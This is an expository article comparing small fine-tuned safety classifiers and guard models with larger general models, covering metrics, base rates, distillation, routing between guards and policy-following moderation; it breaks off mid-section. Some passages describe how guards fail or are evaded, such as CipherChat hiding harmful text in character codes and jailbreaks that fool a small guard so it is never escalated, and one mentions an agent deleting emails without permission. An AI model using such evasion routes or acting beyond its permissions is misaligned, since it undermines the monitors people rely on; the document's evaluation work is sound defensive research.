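# Small models fine-tuned for one safety property compared with larger general models

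## What is compared, and how safety is scored

A language model is a program that produces or classifies text, and a safety property is a requirement that it avoid one particular kind of failure, such as inventing facts or explaining how to make a weapon. Developers can fine-tune a small model for one such property, which makes it a specialist. They can also use a generalist, a larger model trained for many tasks, and describe the safety task in its prompt, the text it receives as instructions. Some products combine the two. Specialists are usually cheaper to run, and their developers often report that they are also more accurate than models many times their size. Whether that advantage is real, and whether it holds on new data or after further training, depends heavily on which models are compared and how they are scored.

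### How a small model becomes a specialist

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. A specialist usually has fewer than about 10 billion of them, while generalists can have hundreds of billions. The count is only a rough guide to running cost, because many recent models use a fraction of their parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety classifier with 28.7 billion parameters that uses 3.2 billion per token. The paper tests it against generalists including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters and uses 8 billion for each token it reads and 16 billion for each it writes. The total is unknown for closed models, so calling them larger is an assumption, though a fairly safe one. *RePolicy* (2026), which tests safety classifiers against generalists such as GPT-5.4, identifies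 the closed models by version because their makers do not disclose parameter counts.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller set of examples labelled with the right answer, such as messages marked "harmful" or "safe", adjusting its parameters to make the right answers more probable. The specialist's base model is the model as it was before safety fine-tuning. It may already have had other training, for instance in holding a conversation.

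Adjusting every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the model's weight matrices and trains a small correction to each, which is the product of two thin matrices. The number of trained parameters per matrix is the rank (the width of the thin matrices) times the sum of the original matrix's two dimensions, according to *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 parameters instead of about 16.8 million. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports up to 10,000 times fewer trained parameters for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

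In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers and needs no example answers. A program or a second model scores what it produces, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In distillation, a small model (the student) trains on labels or explanations written by a larger model (the teacher). *Position* (2026), a paper on language models in business, points out that the student learns to match the teacher's behaviour, which is not necessarily the true rule. The student can therefore learn the teacher's mistakes. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023) trained small models on a larger one's labels and reasons. *Efficient Toxic Content Detection by Bootstrapping and Distilling Large Language Models* (2023) did the same for toxic text and, where true labels were available, kept the teacher's explanations only if its answer was right.

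One specialist model may go through several of these steps. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) built an 8-billion-parameter detector of faithfulness hallucinations, which are claims that the source document does not support. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, labeled pairs of documents and claims and explained each label. The researchers discarded every example on which the larger model disagreed with the dataset's existing label, along with explanations that did not make the correct label more probable. After a further check for variety, they fine-tuned the small model on the remaining examples. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, giving it one point for a correct verdict, one for the correct format, and one if its explanation led an untuned model to the correct verdict.

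### Judging text and producing it

Safety benchmarks mix two tasks, judging existing text and producing new text. A guard model judges whether a prompt or an answer is allowed under a policy, the written list of forbidden categories. A fact-checking model judges a claim by comparing it with a document. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that judges text using another model's activations, the intermediate numbers that model computes as it processes text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a production system in which a linear probe screens first and a heavier ensemble forms the second stage. The answering model does the second task, producing the reply to the user.

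A guard model fails when it misses harm or flags safe content, while an answering model fails when it gives a harmful reply, invents something or refuses a harmless request. The same dataset can be used to test both kinds of model. WildGuardTest, for example, has labels for harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by Artificial Analysis in partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia, uses only the prompt labels. A guard model's results on prompts are a poor guide to its results on responses. In tests by Ovalle and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B caught 66.1% of harmful requests but only 35.4% of harmful responses when allowed to flag 5% of safe items.

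A refusal can be treated as a judgement that a prompt is harmful, so a model that answers prompts can be compared directly with a separate judge. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares probes with the refusals of the same models whose activations the probes use, at an equal false-alarm rate. When harmful prompts used persuasive framing, refusals caught 4.7% of them and most probes caught more, up to 26%. When the prompts were only reworded, refusals caught 64.8% and most probes caught fewer. A separate judge has to improve on the answering model's own refusals, and the probes did so only against some attacks.

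### What the specialist is compared with

Many published comparisons put a specialist against a larger generalist. They can show a buyer which of two available systems does better on a given test and what each costs to run, but not why one does better. The specialist may lead because of its training, because the generalist was poorly prompted, or because the specialist's makers wrote the test. Ovalle and colleagues, who work at the AI company Reflection, found that their classifier beat every generalist they tried on the company's own benchmark, which covers the same 14 categories of harm that the classifier was trained on. On public benchmarks, after they removed items whose labels conflicted with their policy, the best generalist did slightly better on average but used several times as much compute.

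Comparing a specialist with its own base model shows only what the safety fine-tuning added, and only if everything else stays the same, including the prompt. Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models and the general gpt-oss models OpenAI made them from, but it gave the guard models a detailed policy with examples and the general models a short instruction. Any difference in results could therefore come from the training or from the prompt. The firm describes the general models' results as exploratory. Even if fine-tuning alone explains a gain over a weak base model, a model ten times the size without that fine-tuning might do better still.

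A distilled specialist can also be compared with the teacher that supplied its labels, to show how much of the teacher's skill the cheaper model retains. Si and colleagues report that their teacher averaged 84.4 across twelve hallucination-detection tasks, compared with 82.1 for OpenAI's o3 and 76.1 for GPT-4o. A student could therefore score well above GPT-4o and still fall well short of its teacher. It could also outperform the teacher if true labels had been used to remove the teacher's errors from its training data, but only a test with independent answers would reveal this. If the teacher also labelled the test, a perfect score would show only that the student had matched the teacher's answers.

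### The scores and their blind spots

A detector is meant to find harmful items, and a fact-checker usually unsupported claims. The last two rows of the table cover models that generate answers.

| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
| Recall | Share of harmful items that the detector flags |
| False-positive rate | Share of safe items that the detector flags |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that really are harmful |
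| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) |
| AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | Probability that a random harmful item gets a higher score than a random safe one; 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect |
| Attack success rate | Share of attempted attacks that obtain the forbidden behaviour |
| Over-refusal rate | Share of harmless requests that the model declines |

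Most detectors compute a number for each item and flag the item when that number reaches a threshold. F1 describes a detector at one threshold, and two detectors with the same F1 can perform very differently at another. In the tests by Ovalle and colleagues, their classifier and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had almost equal F1 on requests, 88.8% and 88.5%. With thresholds set so that each flagged at most 5% of safe requests, the classifier caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. DeepSeek flagged 8.6% of safe requests in its ordinary verdicts, and its scores clustered near 0 and 1, so a threshold strict enough to meet the 5% limit also excluded many correct detections. At a 10% limit, the two were nearly equal, catching 88.6% and 87.3% of harmful requests.

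AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is useful for comparing rankings but unreliable for checking a deployed detector. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of benign prompts and then replaced the underlying model with an updated version. In the worst of 18 cases, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in all 18. Harmful prompts still ranked above benign ones, but many benign ones now scored above the old threshold.

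An attack success rate means little unless the paper states what counts as success. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) observes that unsafe text produced by a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals) is not equivalent to an unauthorised email sent by an agent. In most papers ASR stands for attack success rate, so lower is better, but *ConceptGuard* (2025) uses it for "attack safety rate", the share of unsafe prompts that the model blocks, so higher is better.

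A model's measured over-refusal rate depends on which harmless requests are in the test. XSTest contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, which were written to include words that often appear in unsafe prompts. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai and found that its safeguards raised the refusal rate by 0.38%. Ordinary traffic contains few prompts like XSTest's safe ones, so the two tests' figures are not comparable. Some tests cannot measure over-refusal at all. The HarmBench requests that Ovalle and colleagues used include no safe items, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

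All these scores also depend on the labels being correct. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on a small guard model, reports that a notable portion of the model's false positives were prompts that arguably deserved a flag. A lead of a point or two on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

### Why base rates matter

Precision and F1 depend on both the detector and the base rate, which is the share of harmful items in the data. As an example, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate is run on 10,000 messages.

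| Harmful share | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 250 | 95% | 0.92 |
| 5% | 450 | 50 | 475 | 49% | 0.63 |
| 1% | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% | 0.26 |

The detector is the same in every row. At a base rate of 1% it still catches 90 of the 100 harmful messages, but the 9,900 safe ones produce 495 false alarms, and more than five alarms in six are wrong. With base rate *p*, recall *R* and false-positive rate *F*, the formula, which *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives for rare events in general, is:

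precision = *pR* ÷ (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

The false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for half the alarms to be right at a base rate of 1%. A detector that starts with few false alarms loses much less precision when the base rate falls. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) calculates that a spam filter with 98.66% recall and a 0.82% false-positive rate has a precision of 99.18% on balanced data and 86.36% when 5% of messages are spam.

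Two Polish studies of one guard model, the 124-million-parameter HerBERT-PL-Guard, show the effect of base rates in practice. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.816 on a benchmark in which 43.7% of items were harmful, the highest score of any system tested. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 3,000 random prompts from real users, the same model raised false alarms on 4.70%, and only 31.55% of its flags were correct. Recall is unknown because the annotators looked only at texts that some classifier had flagged. Both teams make competing classifiers, and the studies differ in their labels as well as their base rates, but Górski and colleagues accept each result as correct for the traffic on which it was measured.

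A very high base rate can also make scores misleading. In *Gadzi Język*, a Polish test set, 97% of prompts concern crime. Górski and colleagues calculate that a classifier that flags every prompt for crime, and never flags any other category, would score 0.910 on micro F1, which pools the decisions for all categories. Papers can guard against this by reporting precision at several base rates, as *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial moderation service, does for 1%, 5% and 10%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends stating the assumed base rate with every precision figure.

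### When the data change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on later. New inputs are the most familiar kind. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts. The AUROC was 0.996 on unseen samples from those datasets. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the combined AUROC was 0.912.

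When a guard model is tested on new policies, the text may stay the same while the rules change. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), which covers guard models for images, includes images that are acceptable under one policy and forbidden under another. It also holds some policies back from training.

New base rates change the mix of harmful and safe items but not recall or the false-positive rate, and this kind of shift is the easiest to correct. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied systems that answer only when confident enough, and found that precision had fallen to 0.753 under a changed mix. Correcting for the known new base rate raised it to 0.935, but the system then left more than half of the cases undecided. No such correction works when the right label for a given input changes, because the inputs look the same as before and only fresh labels reveal the difference. A new policy can change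 labels in this way, so a guard model's unlabelled traffic may not show that its verdicts are out of date.

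## The case for small models trained for one property

A guard model only has to decide whether a message breaks a policy. It does not have to reply, so it can do without most of a large model's knowledge. Many of these decisions are also easy. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared two of Meta's guard models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on the WildGuardMix test set. The larger model was right and the smaller one wrong on only 5.27% of items.

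Some safety decisions need only a very simple model. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that only counts words and short runs of letters. On a test of seven kinds of harm, it had a macro-F1 (the plain average of each category's F1) of 0.529, against 0.556 for an 8-billion-parameter guard model. But it flagged 25.2% of harmless prompts, many of them chosen because they look like violations, while the large guard flagged 4.8%. Harmful vocabulary is easy to spot, but a very small model may not be enough for the harder task of recognising when that vocabulary is used harmlessly.

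Supporters also argue that general training optimises for something other than the safety property. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, call the usual pretraining objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a web page is different from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Fine-tuning on labelled examples trains a model directly on the wanted behaviour. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, fine-tuned existing guard models on labelled examples covering their own list of 15 unsafe categories. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, improved from 66.5% to 87.4% accuracy at telling safe from unsafe conversations. An 8-billion-parameter model from the same family reached 76.1% without the extra training. The test items came from the same sources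 as the training items, which favours the fine-tuned model. The argument about general training is also weaker than it was in 2022, because developers now train general models to refuse harmful requests.

Cost matters because a guard has to read every message, including the harmless majority. In *HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024), a 435-million-parameter guard processed the WildGuardMix test set for $0.022 of rented computing, compared with $0.083 for the 8-billion-parameter guard that had labelled some of its training data. The smaller guard needed 3.4 GB of memory instead of 28.8 GB. It had 5% of the parameters but still cost 26% as much to run. On ordinary processors without a graphics chip, only a small guard may be fast enough to be practical. Cruz Filho and colleagues measured about 24 milliseconds per request for a small classifier on such hardware, where guards with billions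 of parameters take seconds.

A company can replace a separate checker without changing the answering model, as with the safeguards in *Constitutional Classifiers*. It can also adjust a checker without any training, by moving the threshold for one category of harm. When a new attack appears, a small guard is quicker to retrain. Lee, Seong and colleagues tested this with CipherChat, an attack that hides harmful text in numeric character codes. At first, neither their small guard nor its 8-billion-parameter teacher could detect it. After 200 training steps, which took the small guard half as long as the teacher, the small guard scored above 0.9 on AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect), while the teacher still struggled. The attack dataset had only 25 pairs of instructions and responses, so the result is only an encouraging example.

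### InstructGPT and the 100-fold size gap

The best-known early result in favour of small models came from models that write text rather than judge it. OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, which the researchers used to fine-tune these models. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train each GPT-3 model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

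Raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples that helped it follow instructions. The final reinforcement-learning run for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that investing more in this kind of training was more cost-effective than building larger models, at least for their customers' tasks.

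The safety results are less favourable to the small model. The table gives automatic scores on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, and on 5,000 text openings from RealToxicityPrompts. The toxicity figures are average scores from Perspective, an automatic toxicity rater, so lower is better.

| Measure | GPT-3 1.3B | GPT-3 175B | InstructGPT 1.3B | InstructGPT 175B |
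|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 31.2% | 28.4% | 29.7% | 71.2% |
| True and informative answers | 19.3% | 25.1% | 28.5% | 68.9% |
| Toxicity, no instruction | 0.228 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity, told to be respectful | 0.211 | 0.233 | 0.179 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity, told to be offensive | 0.250 | 0.285 | 0.263 | 0.400 |

The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text, but there was almost no difference without that request. It was about as truthful as GPT-3, while the 175-billion-parameter version was much more truthful. Size does not fully explain this gap. The researchers had mixed ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning to protect the models' other skills, and a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained without that text gave true answers 54.6% of the time.

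When working from a supplied text, InstructGPT models also added unsupported information less often than GPT-3, in 21% of cases compared with 41%. This result pools all three model sizes, so it does not show how the smallest one did.

Nobody tested whether the small, 1.3-billion-parameter model could refuse harmful requests or resist jailbreaks. In training, the researchers prioritized helpfulness to the user, even when the user requested harmful text, and left refusal for later work. The small model was also trained on many tasks, including story-writing, brainstorming and summarizing, so it was not a specialist. The larger model it was compared with had received none of this training, which developers now give to large models too. InstructGPT showed that training aimed at a goal can outweigh a hundredfold difference in size, but not whether a small model can beat a large one when both have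 been trained for the same goal.

### Skill borrowed from larger models

A much larger model wrote the training labels and explanations for FaithLens, the hallucination detector, and distillation is common among guard models too. Critics of the case for specialists therefore argue that a specialist's accuracy is evidence of what scale can do, and that someone still has to build the large model.

The usual reply is that the large model is then needed only once. Cruz Filho and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters, to label about 97,000 prompts in roughly 7.9 hours on a graphics chip with 8 GB of memory. They trained small student models on those labels and tested them against labels from sources the teacher had not influenced. The table compares the teacher with three of the students. The harmless prompts are the ones that the word-counting classifier so often flagged.

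| Model | Parameters | Macro-F1, standard prompts | Macro-F1, adversarial prompts | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 8B | 0.556 | 0.588 | 4.8% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 0.5B | 0.503 | 0.568 | 3.8% | 70.8% |
| DistilBERT student | 66M | 0.500 | 0.618 | 10.3% | 77.1% |
| MiniLM student | 22M | 0.499 | 0.596 | 20.7% | not given |

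The differences between teacher and students are within sampling error on adversarial prompts, but the teacher is ahead on standard prompts. DistilBERT catches more harm than its teacher but flags twice as many harmless prompts, and MiniLM flags four times as many. The 0.5-billion-parameter student comes closest to being a substitute for the teacher, with slightly fewer detections and slightly fewer false alarms. The teacher and all the students did badly on harmful advice and non-violent crime. Cruz Filho and colleagues blame unclear definitions of these categories, since a model hundreds of times larger also did badly on them.

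The students could also have learned the teacher's mistakes. Llama Guard 3 often failed to mark personal information, and it labeled some prompts safe from two collections that contain only harmful requests. The researchers found these errors, corrected 1,711 of the personal-information labels, and corrected or dropped about 240 of the others. In a test on one small network, the corrections made no measurable difference to the scores.

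A student need not depend on its teacher for everything. The guard in *HarmAug* trained on two signals at once, with the loss

(1 − λ) × (difference from the teacher's output) + λ × (error on the dataset's labels)

and λ set to 0.5, so that each signal had equal weight. It averaged an F1 of 0.736 on four benchmarks, compared with 0.708 for the teacher. The average hides a split. The student led on ToxicChat and on WildGuardMix, whose training portion it had learned from. It trailed on HarmBench, and on OpenAI's moderation dataset it scored 0.724 to the teacher's 0.806. It had probably learned WildGuardMix's idea of harm better than the teacher had, which is a different achievement from judging harm better in general.

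*Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) describes a guard model compressed to 0.4 GB, compared with 14.9 GB for the 8-billion-parameter model that taught it. On Meta's internal test data, distillation raised the small model's F1 by 1.3 points over ordinary fine-tuning, so most of its skill came from sources other than the teacher's outputs. It still had a lower English F1 than the teacher (0.904 compared with 0.939) and twice the teacher's false-positive rate.

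The argument for small models holds up on cost, because a few hours of labelling can support a cheap model that runs on millions of messages. The labelling has to be done once for each policy, however, since a new list of forbidden categories needs new labels. Even on this argument, better large models will be useful for making better small ones.

### Using both

Many builders of small guards want to use them together with larger ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) calls a single guard "a single point of failure" and proposes a stack in which a 0.8-billion-parameter guard reads every request, a larger guard decides the borderline cases, and people review what remains uncertain. The stack includes a larger guard because size still helps. In tests for *TRACE* (2026), guards built on larger base models detected harm better than smaller guards from the same family.

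The simplest way to divide the work between a small guard and a large one is to send the large one only the cases that the small one classifies with low confidence. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) pairs a 147-million-parameter classifier with an 8-billion-parameter guard this way. With the confidence threshold at 0.95, the large guard received 43% of prompts and 35% of responses, and the pair had an F1 of 77.4% on prompts and 65.0% on responses in PolyGuard, a multilingual benchmark. Raising the threshold to 0.99 increased F1 to 81.1% and 70.2%, but the large guard received 62% of prompts and 58% of responses, so the pair saved much less computation.

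SafeRoute tries to be more selective. Low confidence is a sign that the small guard may be wrong, but it gives no indication that the large guard would do better. If both would make the same mistake, the second check costs money and changes nothing. Lee and colleagues therefore trained a router to look for inputs on which the large guard would help:

1. They ran the 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter guards on training examples whose correct labels they had.
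2. They marked an example 1 if the small guard was wrong and the large one right, and 0 in every other case, including those where both were wrong.
3. Few examples earned a 1, so they had another model write seven paraphrases of each example and marked those in the same way.
4. They trained a small neural network to predict the mark from the small guard's last-layer activations. The guard computes these anyway for its own verdict, so the router adds little cost.
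5. In use, the small guard reads every input. If the router's score is above 0.5, the large guard decides. Otherwise the small guard's verdict stands.

Across six benchmarks, the router sent an average of 19.7% of inputs to the large guard. The average F1 with the router was 0.755, compared with 0.672 for the small guard alone and 0.750 for the large one alone. The researchers recomputed these figures after finding a formatting error in their inputs. The combination can beat the large guard because it keeps some correct verdicts from the small guard on inputs the large one would have got wrong. It beat the large guard on four of the six benchmarks, two of which came from the same dataset as the router's training examples.

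Running time fell by less than one might expect from the 19.7% figure, because every input still passes through the small guard. On the WildGuardMix prompts, the large guard took 50.8 seconds, the small one 11.0 and the routed pair 25.2. The share of inputs escalated could also be quite different in a real product. Between 7% and 45% of the items in these benchmarks were harmful, and the share is far lower in most ordinary traffic.

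The router was not very accurate. Its F1 at finding the inputs that needed the large guard averaged 0.50, compared with 0.35 for the best method based on the small guard's uncertainty. If the router fails to send on an input that needs the large guard, the small guard's mistake stands, and harmful text gets through or a harmless message is blocked. Sending on an input unnecessarily usually just adds a little time, though the large guard occasionally overturns a correct verdict.

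Lee and colleagues also derived a limit on the damage:

loss with the router ≤ loss with perfect routing + *M* × √(share of inputs routed wrongly)

Here the loss is the average penalty for assigning a low probability to the correct label, and *M* measures how far apart the two guards' losses typically are. With 4% of inputs misrouted, the added loss is at most 0.2 × *M*. Lowering that limit to 0.1 × *M* requires cutting misrouted inputs to 1%. If the two guards nearly always agree, *M* is small and misrouting does little harm. However, the formula does not distinguish missed attacks from false alarms, and a company may care much more about one than the other.

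Even perfect routing cannot correct mistakes that both guards make. On WildGuardMix responses, it would have produced an F1 of 0.815. Attackers can also exploit the routing, because a jailbreak that fools the small guard never reaches the large one unless the router recognises it as hard. The HarmBench results are somewhat reassuring, because the router escalated persuasion attacks more often than any other kind, and those were the attacks on which the large guard improved most over the small one.

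### Dividing the work by type of threat

Mo and colleagues' RouteGuard system divides inputs by subject instead of difficulty. Its premise is that one model trained on many kinds of harm learns each less well because the rules differ. For example, an AI agent that deletes emails without permission has broken a rule, but its messages may contain nothing that looks like hate speech or a cyberattack. The researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy task interference.

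To test for it, they built GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 conversations from nine existing datasets. Three commercial models labelled every conversation, and human annotators settled the 12,327 on which the models disagreed. The researchers grouped the 15 unsafe categories into five domains and fine-tuned a separate 0.6-billion-parameter expert for each. They compared the experts with single models trained on all the categories. The scores are macro-F1 within each domain, in percent.

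| Domain | 0.6B expert | 0.6B single model | 8B single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 94.4 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 83.7 | 80.6 | 81.4 |
| Physical harm | 78.6 | 73.1 | 78.3 |
| Social risks | 70.7 | 68.9 | 74.2 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.5 | 82.6 | 82.8 |

The gain on agent safety is large, and making the single model 13 times bigger recovers little of it, so lack of capacity is unlikely to be the main reason the single model does worse. Making the experts larger also improved them little, which fits the idea that each decision is narrow. But the 8-billion-parameter single model beat the small experts on social risks, which include hate speech and misinformation, and on non-violent misconduct, where even the 0.6-billion-parameter single model was ahead. Interference seems to be a problem mainly for categories that are unlike the rest.

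In the full system, a router lists the domains that may apply to the conversation. The experts for those domains each identify any violations, and the system combines their answers. If the router lists no domains, no expert runs and the conversation counts as safe.

The system did only slightly better than a single model on data from the same sources as the training set. With an 8-billion-parameter router, it scored a macro-F1 of 71.0% across the categories, compared with 70.5% for a single fine-tuned model of that size. Its advantage was clearer on two held-out datasets, where its micro-F1 was 53.0% and the best single model's was 46.4%, though both had fallen from above 70%.

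Mo and colleagues do not report what share of conversations the router sent to the experts. About half of GuardZoo is unsafe, so a perfect router would have sent about half. That share affects total compute less than it does in SafeRoute, because the best versions of RouteGuard run a router with 4 billion or 8 billion parameters on every message, and each expert is far smaller. The benefit for a company is mainly easier maintenance. It can train an expert for a new threat without changing the existing ones, then update the router with a sample of data from every domain. When the researchers instead fine-tuned a single model on one domain after another, its accuracy at naming categories fell.

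Routing errors are more dangerous in RouteGuard than in SafeRoute. SafeRoute checks every conversation with at least the small guard, but a harmful conversation that RouteGuard's router wrongly classifies as safe gets no further check. Sending the conversation only to the wrong expert has much the same effect, because each expert was trained to answer "none" to violations outside its domain. For the same reason, adding an unnecessary expert does little damage. With the same five experts, replacing RouteGuard's router with one that copied the domains of the most similar training conversations lowered macro-F1 from 71.0% to 48.6%.

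## The case for larger general models

Each expert in RouteGuard recognises only the kinds of violation in its own training data. Supporters of larger general models see the same weakness in every specialist. They argue that judging whether a text is harmful or false takes more knowledge of the world than a few thousand labelled examples can supply. For example, whether a question about drug doses is dangerous depends on the drug and on what the user said earlier in the conversation. In *ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on moderation in specialised fields, two 7-billion-parameter guard models caught fewer than half of the harmful prompts about finance, medicine and law when limited to flagging 1% of safe ones.

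Larger models know more, especially in less common languages. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes results for the general models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which have about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. On a multiple-choice knowledge test at the highest reasoning setting, the larger model scored 4.7 points higher in Spanish and 12.3 points higher in Yoruba. On SimpleQA, which consists of short factual questions, the larger model answered 16.8% correctly and the smaller one 6.7%.

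However, the extra knowledge made little difference to moderation. The larger model's F1 was 80.4% on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 76.7% on ToxicChat, compared with 78.7% and 75.9% for the smaller model. Neither dataset focuses on specialist fields or less common languages, where knowledge should matter most.

Supporters also argue that narrow training teaches a model superficial features of its examples. If most of the harmful examples share a vocabulary, a classifier can score well by learning those words. The word-counting classifier that flagged a quarter of harmless prompts fits this account, and so do Fomin's probes, which did worse on datasets they weren't trained on. A larger general model has seen far more varied text, so it should depend less on the quirks of any one dataset.

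### Following a written policy

The most practical argument for larger general models is that their rules can be changed without retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional safety classifier learns a policy only indirectly, from thousands of examples that people have labeled according to it. The classifier infers the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common, so when the policy changes, someone has to label new examples and train it again. A model that can reason about instructions gets the policy in its prompt, along with the content to judge, so changing the rules only means editing the text. OpenAI recommends this approach for new or changing harms, subtle subjects, and risks with too few examples to train a good classifier.

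OpenAI tested the approach by giving models several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if the model labelled the text correctly under every policy.

| Model | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal to OpenAI) | 52.2% |

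These results support having the model read the policy, but they don't show that the model needs to be large. The general 120-billion-parameter model scored only 0.4 points higher than the general 20-billion-parameter one. Fine-tuning the smaller model to apply policies added 11.5 points, which brought it level with gpt-5-thinking. The fine-tuned model is a specialist, although it is larger than most.

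Smaller models can also learn to apply custom policies. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) describes 8-billion-parameter guard models that were trained to reason before answering and had F1 scores of about 0.84 to 0.91 on two benchmarks of custom policies. Llama Guard also accepts a policy in its prompt, according to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026). Larger general models can still outperform such guards on policies unlike those the guards were trained on.

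Another reply is to make retraining easier. Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues (2025), in *PAM*, turned written policies into labelled training examples without human annotators. A change of policy still requires a training run, but no longer weeks of labelling. The resulting filters ran 5 to 100 times faster than reasoning models that read the policy each time, and they were more accurate on four new tests that the researchers designed themselves, covering age restrictions, diets, cultural norms and the limits of medical advice.

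OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning about every item is too slow and expensive for a large platform. In some of its launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total compute. The company therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the relevant content to the reasoning model.

### Measuring whether safety rises with capability

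The last argument for larger general models is that safety improves with capability, so a developer who moves to a better model gets some safety without separate safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this premise. Ren and colleagues saw a link between safety scores and capability mainly as a problem, because it lets a company present ordinary progress as safety research, which they call safetywashing. The correlations they measured also help a buyer estimate which safety properties tend to come with capability.

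The method has five steps:

1. Collect every model's scores on a set of capability benchmarks in a matrix *B*, with one row per model and one column per benchmark.
2. Rescale each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counts for more because its scores are more spread out.
3. Find the first principal component, PC₁, which is the set of benchmark weights that separates the models most.
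4. Multiply each model's rescaled scores by these weights and add them up. The result, (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ for model *i*, is its capability score.
5. Orient each safety benchmark so that higher means safer, then calculate the Spearman correlation between safety and capability, which compares the models' rank orders.

The researchers compared 26 chat models, with between 0.5 billion and 180 billion parameters, on 12 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. One component explained 70.8% of the variation in their results, so a single number summarizes capability reasonably well. That number isn't a measure of size, since Llama-3 8B scored 1.10, almost the same as the older Llama-2 70B at 1.21.

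An invented case with four models and two capability benchmarks shows the arithmetic.

| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resistance to flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | −1.40 | 35 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 40 | −1.21 | 30 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 0.76 | 50 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 1.84 | 60 | 40 |

The maths scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 22.4, so model A's score of 20 standardises to −1.34. Its knowledge score standardises to −0.63. Because there are only two benchmarks and they are positively correlated, the first principal component weights them equally, at 1/√2 or about 0.71. Model A's capability score is therefore 0.71 × (−1.34 − 0.63), or −1.40.

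When there are no ties, the Spearman correlation for *n* models is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

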